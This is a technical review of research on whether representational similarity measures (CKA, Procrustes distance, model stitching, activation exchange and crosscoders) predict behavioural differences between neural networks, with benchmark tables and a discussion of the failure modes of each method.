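A rank correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't matter that one measure runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 2. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to turn into something an adopter can use. Take any two networks other than the reference. They are concordant if the one at the larger distance also has the larger gap in behaviour, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With $C$ the share of concordant pairs and $D$ the share of discordant ones, $\tau = C - D$. If there are no ties, $C + D = 1$, and so

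$$C = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ can be converted into the chance that the measure puts two randomly chosen networks in the right order. A $\tau$ of 0 means a 50% chance, and a $\tau$ of 0.5 means 75%. Every pair counts equally, including pairs of networks with nearly the same accuracy, where choosing the worse one would matter little.

Some later studies have no reference and correlate similarity with behaviour over all pairs of networks instead. Ten networks give 45 pairs.

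### Four benchmarks from 2021

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to four kinds of variation. The first benchmark covers all 12 layers of ten BERT-base models pretrained from different seeds, and all 14 layers of five small image networks (ResNet-14). Its measure of behaviour is the accuracy of a linear probe on each layer. The second repeats the component-deletion test with ten seeds. The third uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT copies, and its measure of behaviour is each copy's accuracy on the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

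Ding and colleagues call the fourth a challenge set. For text, it includes 100 BERT-medium models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, and their accuracy on two stress tests involving antonyms and numbers. For images, it includes 100 ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and their accuracy on 19 types of image corruption, such as added noise or altered contrast.

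| Benchmark | What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes $\rho$ | CKA $\rho$ | PWCCA $\rho$ | Pairs that CKA orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text | Seed, layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 1, text | Seed, layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 1, images | Seed, layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – | 68% |
| 1, images | Seed, layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – | 63% |
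| 2, text | Seed, deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 78% |
| 3, text | Fine-tuning seed | HANS accuracy | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 66% |
| 4, text | Both seeds | Antonym accuracy | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 4, text | Both seeds | Number accuracy | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 54% |
| 4, images | Training seed | Corrupted-image accuracy | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | 52% |

(PWCCA has no image results because the layers have more neurons than there were inputs.)

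The correlations of about 0.9 in the first two rows come mostly from differences in layer depth. Probe accuracy changes a great deal from BERT's early layers to its late ones but only slightly from seed to seed, so a measure can score well here just by tracking depth. Adopters choose between whole models rather than between layers of one model. The third and fourth benchmarks are closer to that problem because they compare whole models that perform alike on familiar data.

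The HANS results are the more encouraging of the two. Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the measures captured something about how the models would treat HANS sentences without using any as input. CKA ordered two models correctly 66% of the time and PWCCA 71%. PWCCA did best, followed by Procrustes distance and then CKA, and the differences were statistically significant at most layers. PWCCA's sensitivity to the random seed is therefore partly useful here.

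On the challenge set, all three measures performed close to chance. For the number test, the correlations at most layers weren't statistically significant, even though the calculation overstated significance by treating models with the same pretraining seed as independent. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, which left less to predict, and that it may be hard to account for two kinds of seed at once. They also suspect that CKA tracks out-of-distribution errors badly because the largest components dominate it.

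McCoy's 100 models all start from the same pretrained BERT, so every difference between them arose in fine-tuning. If that is why the measures worked on these models, they would be more useful for comparing two fine-tuned versions of one base model than for comparing models with different pretraining. But the two benchmarks also differ in model size and in their tests, so the difference in results may have another cause.

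### The reference was the best model

In the third and fourth benchmarks, the reference was always the model with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. Ding and colleagues chose it because similarity to the best model is more likely to fall as accuracy falls. A poor model may lie on what they call the "periphery", far from the good models and perhaps even further from poor models that make different mistakes.

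An adopter doesn't know which model performs best out of distribution, because finding out would require the test that the comparison is supposed to replace.

Even if the distance between two models' representations correlated perfectly with the gap in their accuracy, it wouldn't show which model scores higher. The best of McCoy's models scored 55% on the hard HANS sentences, and the average was 28%. If the incumbent is the 55% model and the distance implies a gap of 20 points, the candidate must be at 35%, because no model scored above 55%. If the incumbent is an average model, the same gap could put the candidate at 8% or at 48%.

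The correlations in the table are therefore probably higher than one would find with an ordinary incumbent. They apply best to an incumbent with a long record of handling unusual inputs well. In that case, a large distance is a mild warning about the candidate. Even this warning may mean little, since Cui and colleagues also used the network that performed best on corrupted images as their reference and still found only a weak correlation.

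### Twenty-four measures and six tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, ran a much broader comparison, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It has six tests:

- Accuracy difference. Ten networks differ only in seed. Do more similar pairs have closer accuracy?
- Output difference. For the same networks, do more similar pairs give more similar predictions, input by input?
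- Random labels. Groups of five networks trained with different shares of their labels replaced at random. Are networks from the same group more similar than networks from different groups?
- Shortcuts. The groups differ in how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gives away the label.
- Augmentation. The groups differ in how heavily the training data was altered to make the networks ignore irrelevant changes.
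- Layer order. Does similarity fall with the distance between two layers of one network?

All but the last test use the final hidden layer. The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Neighbour overlap here means Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in the union of the two sets. The output row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence.

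| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: neighbour overlap | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: Procrustes | ResNet-18: neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
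| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better. The other three are areas under a precision–recall curve, which reach 1 when every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. A measure that scored pairs at random would get an area roughly equal to the share of pairs that come from the same group. With five groups of five networks, for example, that share is 50 out of 300, or 0.17.

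No measure was best for text, images and graphs alike. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap ranked first for images, and Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three domains. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, which is similar to CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of dot products.

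An adopter should look at the test that matches their concern rather than the overall ranking. The shortcut test uses inputs on which the artificial clue is random, so networks that rely on the clue behave differently from those that don't. This is similar to the problem with McCoy's models. For BERT, CKA scored only 0.38, although it ranked first overall for text. Neighbour overlap and two other neighbour-based measures scored 0.64, the best result of the 24 measures. For ResNet-18, nearly all the commonly used measures separated the groups perfectly or almost perfectly, with SVCCA (0.55) as the main exception.

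Accuracy differences were hard to predict. With BERT, linear regression had a correlation of −0.38, so pairs with higher similarity scores tended to differ more in accuracy. One reason may be that two networks trained from different seeds each get some inputs right that the other gets wrong, and these mostly cancel out, leaving a small accuracy gap. Differences in individual predictions don't cancel in this way, which would explain why most of the better-known measures did better on the output test for BERT.

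These correlations are also imprecise. With 45 pairs, a correlation must be at least about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and that threshold is probably too lenient because each network appears in nine of the pairs. With 24 measures and many combinations of architecture and dataset, some correlations will reach significance by chance.

### Measures that combine several layers

All these results come from comparing one layer at a time, which can miss differences elsewhere in the network. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combined several layers into one comparison and tested it on both benchmarks.

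Their measure, AD-CKA, starts from the centered matrix of dot products at each chosen layer, $C_l$, for $N$ inputs. It turns each matrix into a table of probabilities,

$$P_l = \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha_l C_l,$$

with $\alpha_l$ small enough that no entry is negative. Each row adds up to 1, so one can read it as the chances of stepping from one input to each of the others, with similar inputs a little more likely than the rest. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the chances for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The score is the CKA between the two networks' products.

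The algebra is simpler than it looks. Because the rows and columns of each $C_l$ add up to zero, the cross terms vanish:

$$P_2 P_1 = \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha_2 \alpha_1 C_2 C_1.$$

Centering then removes the first term and normalizing removes the constants, so AD-CKA in effect compares the products of the centered dot-product matrices. A component has to be strong in all the chosen layers to have much influence. If one component is half as strong as another in each of five layers, it has 1/32 of the other's strength in the product.

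| Behaviour | Networks | CKA | AD-CKA | Best earlier measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, film reviews | BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy, film reviews | SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Outputs, film reviews | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Outputs, film reviews | SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet100 | ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet100 | VGG-11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
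| Accuracy, ImageNet100 | ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.35 |
| Antonym accuracy | BERT-medium | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Number accuracy | BERT-medium | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

AD-CKA did better than CKA on most of the language tests. A related measure based on distance correlation reached 0.74 for the outputs of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. AD-CKA did worse than CKA on ResNet-18 and on ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer. Khandait and Gerken describe their results on graphs as mixed.

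The last two rows come from the challenge set on which every earlier measure had failed. The Kendall coefficients for AD-CKA are 0.29 and 0.14, so it orders two models correctly about 65% and 57% of the time, compared with 58% and 54% for CKA. The headings for the two coefficients seem to be swapped in Khandait and Gerken's table, judging by Ding and colleagues' figures for the older measures. The reference is still the best model, so the same caution applies.

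The improvement is somewhat puzzling because Ding and colleagues blamed CKA's poor results on its neglect of weak components, which AD-CKA neglects even more. Components that stay strong through many layers may better predict what the network will do, or part of the gain may be luck. Khandait and Gerken used different layers for different tests and architectures. For BERT, they used five layers spread across the network to predict accuracy but only the last two to predict outputs. If they chose these layers after seeing which worked best, the scores will be too high, and an adopter without behavioural data couldn't make the same choice. A test on new models with the layers fixed in advance would show how much of the gain is real.

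### Much higher correlations in vision models

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) reported far stronger agreement in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers, on 17 image sets that ranged from ordinary photographs to sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, usually those of the last hidden layer, to sort images into 16 categories. They then compared the classifiers' predictions in several ways, such as checking whether two models got the same images right and whether they confused the same categories.

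| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear regression | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.64 for CKA is hard to square with 0.04 on corrupted images until one looks at what each study compared.

Bo and colleagues' models are much more varied. They differ in architecture and training method, and some are untrained copies of AlexNet, ResNet and two transformers, with random weights. These untrained networks could account for much of the correlation, and a buyer doesn't need a similarity measure to tell them from trained ones. Bo and colleagues used $d'$, the distance between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups, to quantify how well each measure separates trained from untrained models. It was 3.70 for Procrustes distance and at least 1.82 for every measure of behaviour. By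 a rough calculation, if 4 of the 19 models are untrained and Procrustes distance and behaviour are unrelated apart from this split, their correlation over pairs that include at least one trained model would still be about 0.57.

The two studies also measure behaviour differently. Ding and colleagues used the gap between two accuracy figures, while Bo and colleagues compared predictions image by image, which gives the representational measures more detail to correlate with. Bo and colleagues also took the representations from the same image sets on which they compared behaviour. The BERT and CIFAR-10 benchmarks are a harder test because they examine whether activations on familiar inputs predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar ones.

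Bo and colleagues trained a new classifier on each representation, so the behaviour they measured depends directly on the layer they compared. They acknowledge that reading out the activations in another way could change the results.

Linear regression scored low here, though it exposed a lost neuron in the toy layer, because Bo and colleagues averaged the two directions of prediction. Trained networks predicted the activations of untrained ones well, which raised the average for pairs with little in common. Looking at the two directions separately, or using only the lower score, avoids that problem.

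They also found that the soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual neurons approximately, was the best measure for telling architectures apart but not among the best for tracking behaviour. It separated convolutional networks from transformers with a $d'$ of 1.6. The best behavioural measure had a $d'$ of only 0.65, so these families of models behaved rather alike. This is a reason to be careful with rankings such as the one in *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which scores measures by how well they separate model families and puts RSA first.

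### Robust networks that agree inside and disagree in their answers

Correlations over many networks can hide cases in which representations and behaviour move in opposite directions. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports such a case in adversarially robust networks, which are trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes so that such changes fool them less easily. Jones and colleagues (2022) had argued that robust networks learn much the same representations whatever their architecture or random seed.

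The new study compared seven convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet at several levels of robustness. As robustness increased, the networks' last hidden layers became more similar according to CKA, Procrustes similarity, neighbour overlap and a topological measure, but the networks gave the same label to fewer images.

Lower accuracy could explain part of the fall in agreement. ResNet-50's accuracy, for instance, fell from 75.8% without robust training to 62.8% at the highest level, and networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks agreed considerably less than their accuracies allowed. But they also report that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, so the fall in raw agreement somewhat overstates how much the networks differ.

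They then looked for the source of the disagreement by checking whether the networks' representations were less similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. The three measures of overall geometry and topology gave slightly higher similarity for those images. Neighbour overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

The remaining possible source of disagreement was the final layer, which turns the representation into a label. Klabunde and colleagues removed this layer from each of the most robust networks and trained a new linear layer in its place, using the same simple procedure for all. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement, but they agreed more often than the originals and even more often than standard networks. The exceptions were pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed badly. The original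 disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the original classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers may settle late in training, which leaves the final layers too little time to converge.

This is consistent with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similar representations are sufficient for similar function, because that proof doesn't cover each network's own classifier. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that CKA, RSA and SVCCA can't detect a difference in the classifiers.

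An adopter who has recorded the last hidden layer of both models only needs to apply each model's final layer to get its predictions, and can then count the disagreements directly. If the hidden layers match but the predictions don't, retraining the candidate's final layer may bring its predictions closer to the incumbent's, though the models with retrained final layers in this study lost some accuracy and robustness.

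The rise in similarity also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap increased significantly with robustness when the networks processed ordinary images. The rise was more consistent on "inverted" images, which test whether two networks rely on the same features. To make one, an algorithm starts from a picture of a different class, such as a bird, and adjusts it until a given network's representation of it nearly matches that of a target picture, such as a fish. The result contains the features of the fish that this network uses and few others, so a second network that relies on different features won't recognize the fish. On these images, representations grew more similar with robustness on all three datasets, and predictions did so on both datasets for which the study reports them. Ordinary photographs contain many features that occur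 together, so a comparison on inverted images could expose differences that don't show up on a normal test set.

### Layers that stop changing on unfamiliar data

CKA may also give some information about distribution shift without a second network. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, compared the layers of a single network with one another, first on data from the source it was trained on and then on data from another source. Their convolutional networks estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains and how clumped that matter is, using a map of the universe. Two groups of physicists wrote the simulations, called TNG and SIMBA, and a network trained on one doesn't necessarily work on the other.

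| Maps | Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$, amount of matter | $R^2$, clumping | CKA between different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | TNG | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Mostly low |
| Gas temperature | TNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 | High across large blocks |
| Total matter | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 | Early and late layers differ |
| Total matter | SIMBA | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | Nearly the same as above |

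A negative $R^2$ means the estimates were worse than always guessing the average. The temperature network failed on the other simulation. Its layers had much higher CKA with one another there than on maps like those it was trained on, as if most of them had stopped changing their input. The matter network worked equally well on both simulations, and its CKA heatmap hardly changed.

This kind of check would suit a company with plenty of unlabelled requests, because it needs neither labels nor a reference model. But the evidence is very thin, with two networks and about 50 maps for each comparison. Gondhalekar and colleagues note that the shift between simulations also looks smaller for the matter maps, so the heatmap may have stayed the same because the inputs changed less. Blocks of similar layers can also come from a few dominant inputs, as in the large ResNets. If a candidate's heatmap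 looks very different on recent requests than on the test set, the company has reason to label some of those requests and measure the candidate's accuracy on them.

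## Intervention evidence: stitching, causal tests and shared feature dictionaries

Correlations across many networks are of limited help in judging one particular pair. An engineer who has the weights of both the incumbent and the candidate can instead experiment on them by running part of one network inside the other or by copying activations between them. The engineer can also train a shared dictionary of features on both networks, which can describe a difference as well as detect it. These methods take more work than computing CKA, and all can indicate similarities or differences that aren't real.

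### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights.
2. Run one network, the sender, up to its chosen layer.
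3. Pass the activations through a small new layer, the stitch, which is usually a linear map plus a constant.
4. Feed the result into the other network, the receiver, just after its chosen layer, and let it compute the output.
5. Fit the stitch on training inputs, then measure the combined network's accuracy on test inputs as a share of the receiver's own accuracy.

There are two main ways to fit the stitch. Direct matching uses regression to bring the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's, without using the combined network's output. Task-loss matching trains the stitch so that the combined network gives the right labels or reproduces the receiver's outputs.

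Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed. With task-loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and the worst still kept 80% of it. Direct matching did worse and failed badly at several layers.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* reports that stitching often works from one network to another but not in reverse, because one layer has lost information that the other keeps. An engineer should therefore test stitching between the incumbent and the candidate in both directions.

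### Where stitching accuracy and CKA part

While training a stitch, Csiszárik and colleagues tracked the CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own activations at the same layer. CKA fell as the combined network's performance improved.

They then stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitched ResNets, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. This test is closer to an adopter's problem than Davari and colleagues' tuning experiments are, because it compares an altered layer with the original.

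Two layers with a high CKA can't necessarily be swapped directly, because rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged but can change the next layer's output. A stitching layer can undo the rotation, so stitching accuracy and CKA are both high when two layers differ only by a rotation.

Another experiment limited the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Stitches trained on the task did better than those chosen to preserve as much variance as possible. The directions most useful to the receiver were therefore not simply those with the most variance, which is a problem for any measure that weights directions by variance.

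CKA can still help choose where to stitch. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a model to predict CKA and other similarity scores from two networks' weights, without running either network. Its predictions identified useful stitching points even though it was not trained on any stitching results. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the uncentered version of CKA. It also suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much the stitching layer learns by itself.

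### Networks that rely on different cues can still be stitched

Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Model Stitching* that small ResNets sometimes reached unexpectedly high accuracy when stitched. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) followed this up in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, using ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself within one network, and how often it rated a layer as most similar to its counterpart in a network with a different seed.

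| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Direct matching, regression error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Task-loss matching, stitched accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the stitch learns to produce activations that lead the receiver to the right label but are unlike any it computes from real images.

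Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, raised a more serious objection for adopters. They trained some networks to recognize handwritten digits by shape and others to recognize the background colour. They stitched the colour networks into a shape network, using images that always paired each digit with the same colour. At every layer, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

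The colour networks might have passed on some information about shape without using it themselves. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits in them, and fitted and tested the stitch only on such patches. The receiver had learned from greyscale digits, on which it scored 99%. The combined network sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy.

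They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs into one trained on recordings of birdsong. When joined just before the final layer, the combined network classified ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on its own task. They even successfully stitched clusters of random vectors, with some added noise, into an ImageNet network at several layers.

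Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. This is geometrically plausible because a linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, as long as the centres span nine dimensions. The stitch can then place each cluster where the receiver represents some class, regardless of which feature produced the clusters. When Smith and colleagues added enough noise to blur the clusters, stitching accuracy dropped.

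McCoy's BERT copies could easily have this problem. MNLI has only three labels, so the late layers of every copy probably form three clusters. Stitching two copies on MNLI sentences might work well even if one uses syntax and the other uses word overlap.

Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. A network trained on images with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, couldn't be stitched into a standard ImageNet network well enough to match the standard network's accuracy. The two networks' representations may be incompatible, or training the stitching layer may not have found a good map between them.

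### A stricter version of stitching

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) agree that ordinary stitching can mislead and propose a remedy. For each training image, they make an inverted image for the sender's chosen layer, as in the study of robust networks, but they adjust random noise instead of another picture.

They then fit the stitch on the adjusted images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target. If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it responds to an adjusted image much as it would to the original, and the stitch learns a useful map. If it relies on other cues, the adjusted image is effectively noise to it, and the stitch learns a map that fails on ordinary test images. Training on the correct labels instead wouldn't test whether the networks share cues, because the labels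 don't depend on how the receiver processes the images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four sender networks into the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network trained with another seed, one with self-supervised pretraining, and one that relied on added coloured pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four seemed similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the new method, similarity fell more sharply for each successive sender, and for the network that relied on coloured pixels it quickly dropped to chance. Changing the seed alone lowers the score, so an adopter would still need scores from pairs of networks that differ only in seed as a reference.

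The method also made stitches much less likely to exploit a cue that neither network had learned. However, it has been tested only on image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no true measure of functional similarity exists to check it against. Applying it to language models may be difficult because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps.

### Exchanging activations between models

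Stitching replaces the whole activation vector at a layer. A more precise test replaces only the part that should carry a particular piece of information and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) applies this test to networks that read a series of items and then must produce the same number of response tokens.

Suppose that network $A$ has read two items and network $B$ has read five. The method learns a rotation for each network, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, that gathers the directions carrying the count into the same few coordinates. For two layers of equal width, the new activation vector for $A$ is

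$$h_A' = Q_A^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_A h_A + D\,Q_B h_B\big],$$

where $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Network $A$ therefore receives the count from $B$ and keeps everything else. If the count plays the same role in both networks, $A$ should now produce five responses instead of two. The score is the share of held-out exchanges that lead to the expected output.

Training includes exchanges in both directions and within each network. This makes it harder for the rotations to succeed by exploiting information that a network carries but never uses, which ordinary stitching can do. Comparing ten models also takes only ten rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes 90 maps.

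Grant found that recurrent networks can represent numbers differently depending on the task they have learned. The method also revealed differences between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and counting tasks, where one can calculate the correct output after each exchange. The correct output is much harder to determine for a task like summarizing contracts.

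As with stitching, a colour network and a shape network could well pass this test if colour and digit always agree in the inputs.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Exchanging activations in this way requires a guess about which variable to exchange. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to produce variants that should all use the same algorithm. They then check whether a variant of $A$ is closer to another variant of $A$ than to a variant of $B$, and repeat the check starting from $B$.

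If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of trials in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \lvert p_A + p_B - 1 \rvert.$$

If the variants are thoroughly mixed, both shares are about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If each network's variants always stay together, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Congruity is also 1 when $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$, which could happen if the variants of $B$ are scattered widely around those of $A$, so it helps to check the two shares separately.

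Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers that they had programmed to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones.

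They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve this task with different internal components. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher for unclear reasons.

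The underlying distance is an ordinary linear similarity measure. The variants make it more informative by showing how far apart two networks can be while still using the same algorithm. But making the variants requires knowing which components matter for the task, and finding those in a large model may take more work than testing the candidate's behaviour.

### Dictionaries of shared features

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, describe individual differences between two networks, including ones that nobody thought to test for. They extend sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to a recognizable concept.

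A crosscoder reads both networks' activations for the same input, $h^A$ and $h^B$, and computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature $j$. The feature has a separate direction in each network, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. Leaving out constant terms, training minimizes

$$\Big\lVert h^A - \sum_j f_j d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_j f_j d_j^B \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert\big).$$

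The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction of each network's activations, and the last, an L1 penalty, encourages the crosscoder to use few features at a time. To find features specific to $A$, an analyst computes

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both networks use the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only $A$ does.

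Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one network in two ways:

- Complete shrinkage. If a feature is weaker in one network, the penalty can push its direction there to zero even though the network still uses it.
- Latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with separate features for the two networks. The penalty is the same either way, since $f_j \lVert d_j^A \rVert + f_j \lVert d_j^B \rVert$ doesn't depend on whether one feature or two supply the terms.

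Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. The researchers checked these labels by measuring how well each feature, suitably rescaled, explained the base model's activations. Most of the features had one of the two problems.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the average number of active features per input. Splitting a shared concept now uses two features from that limit instead of one, and no penalty pushes weak directions to zero. The new crosscoder learned more features that were truly specific to the chat model, including some for false information, personal questions and various reasons for refusing a request. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, also uses BatchTopK to avoid the two artefacts.

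### Crosscoders for models with different architectures

Until recently, researchers used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended them to models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They aligned the two models' tokens and trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.

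A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared features because each feature can help reconstruct both networks. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average $r_j$ of only 0.89, which corresponds to a direction in Qwen about an eighth as long as the one in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other.

In simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version usually found more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable in safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

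In the real models, the new version found several Qwen features for Chinese government narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only one broad feature for the Chinese narratives, and it was less exclusive to Qwen. In a second comparison, the new version found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening the Chinese narrative and copyright features changed the models' answers as expected, which is much better evidence of what the features do than a label alone.

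The analyst decides in advance how many features to reserve as exclusive to one model, and training tends to fill them even if the two models are nearly identical, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are. Running the same procedure on a seed pair, where one is available, would show how many apparent differences to expect by chance.

Crosscoders also tend to miss differences that account for little variance, as CKA does, because their training minimizes squared error. But when a crosscoder finds a difference, an engineer can write test inputs for it, which isn't possible with only a CKA score of 0.8. Anthropic has already used feature-level comparison on one of its own models.

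### Requirements and false positives

In the table, a false positive is a mistaken finding of similarity, except for crosscoders, where it is a mistaken finding of a difference.

| Method | Access needed | Training needed | Labels needed | Result | Known or likely false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Activations of both | None | No | Score from 0 to 1 | Few inputs; one dominant component; different cues that agree on the inputs |
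| Stitching, task loss | Sender's activations, receiver's weights | One stitch per direction | Labels or the receiver's outputs | Share of accuracy kept | Different cues; distant layers; clustered noise |
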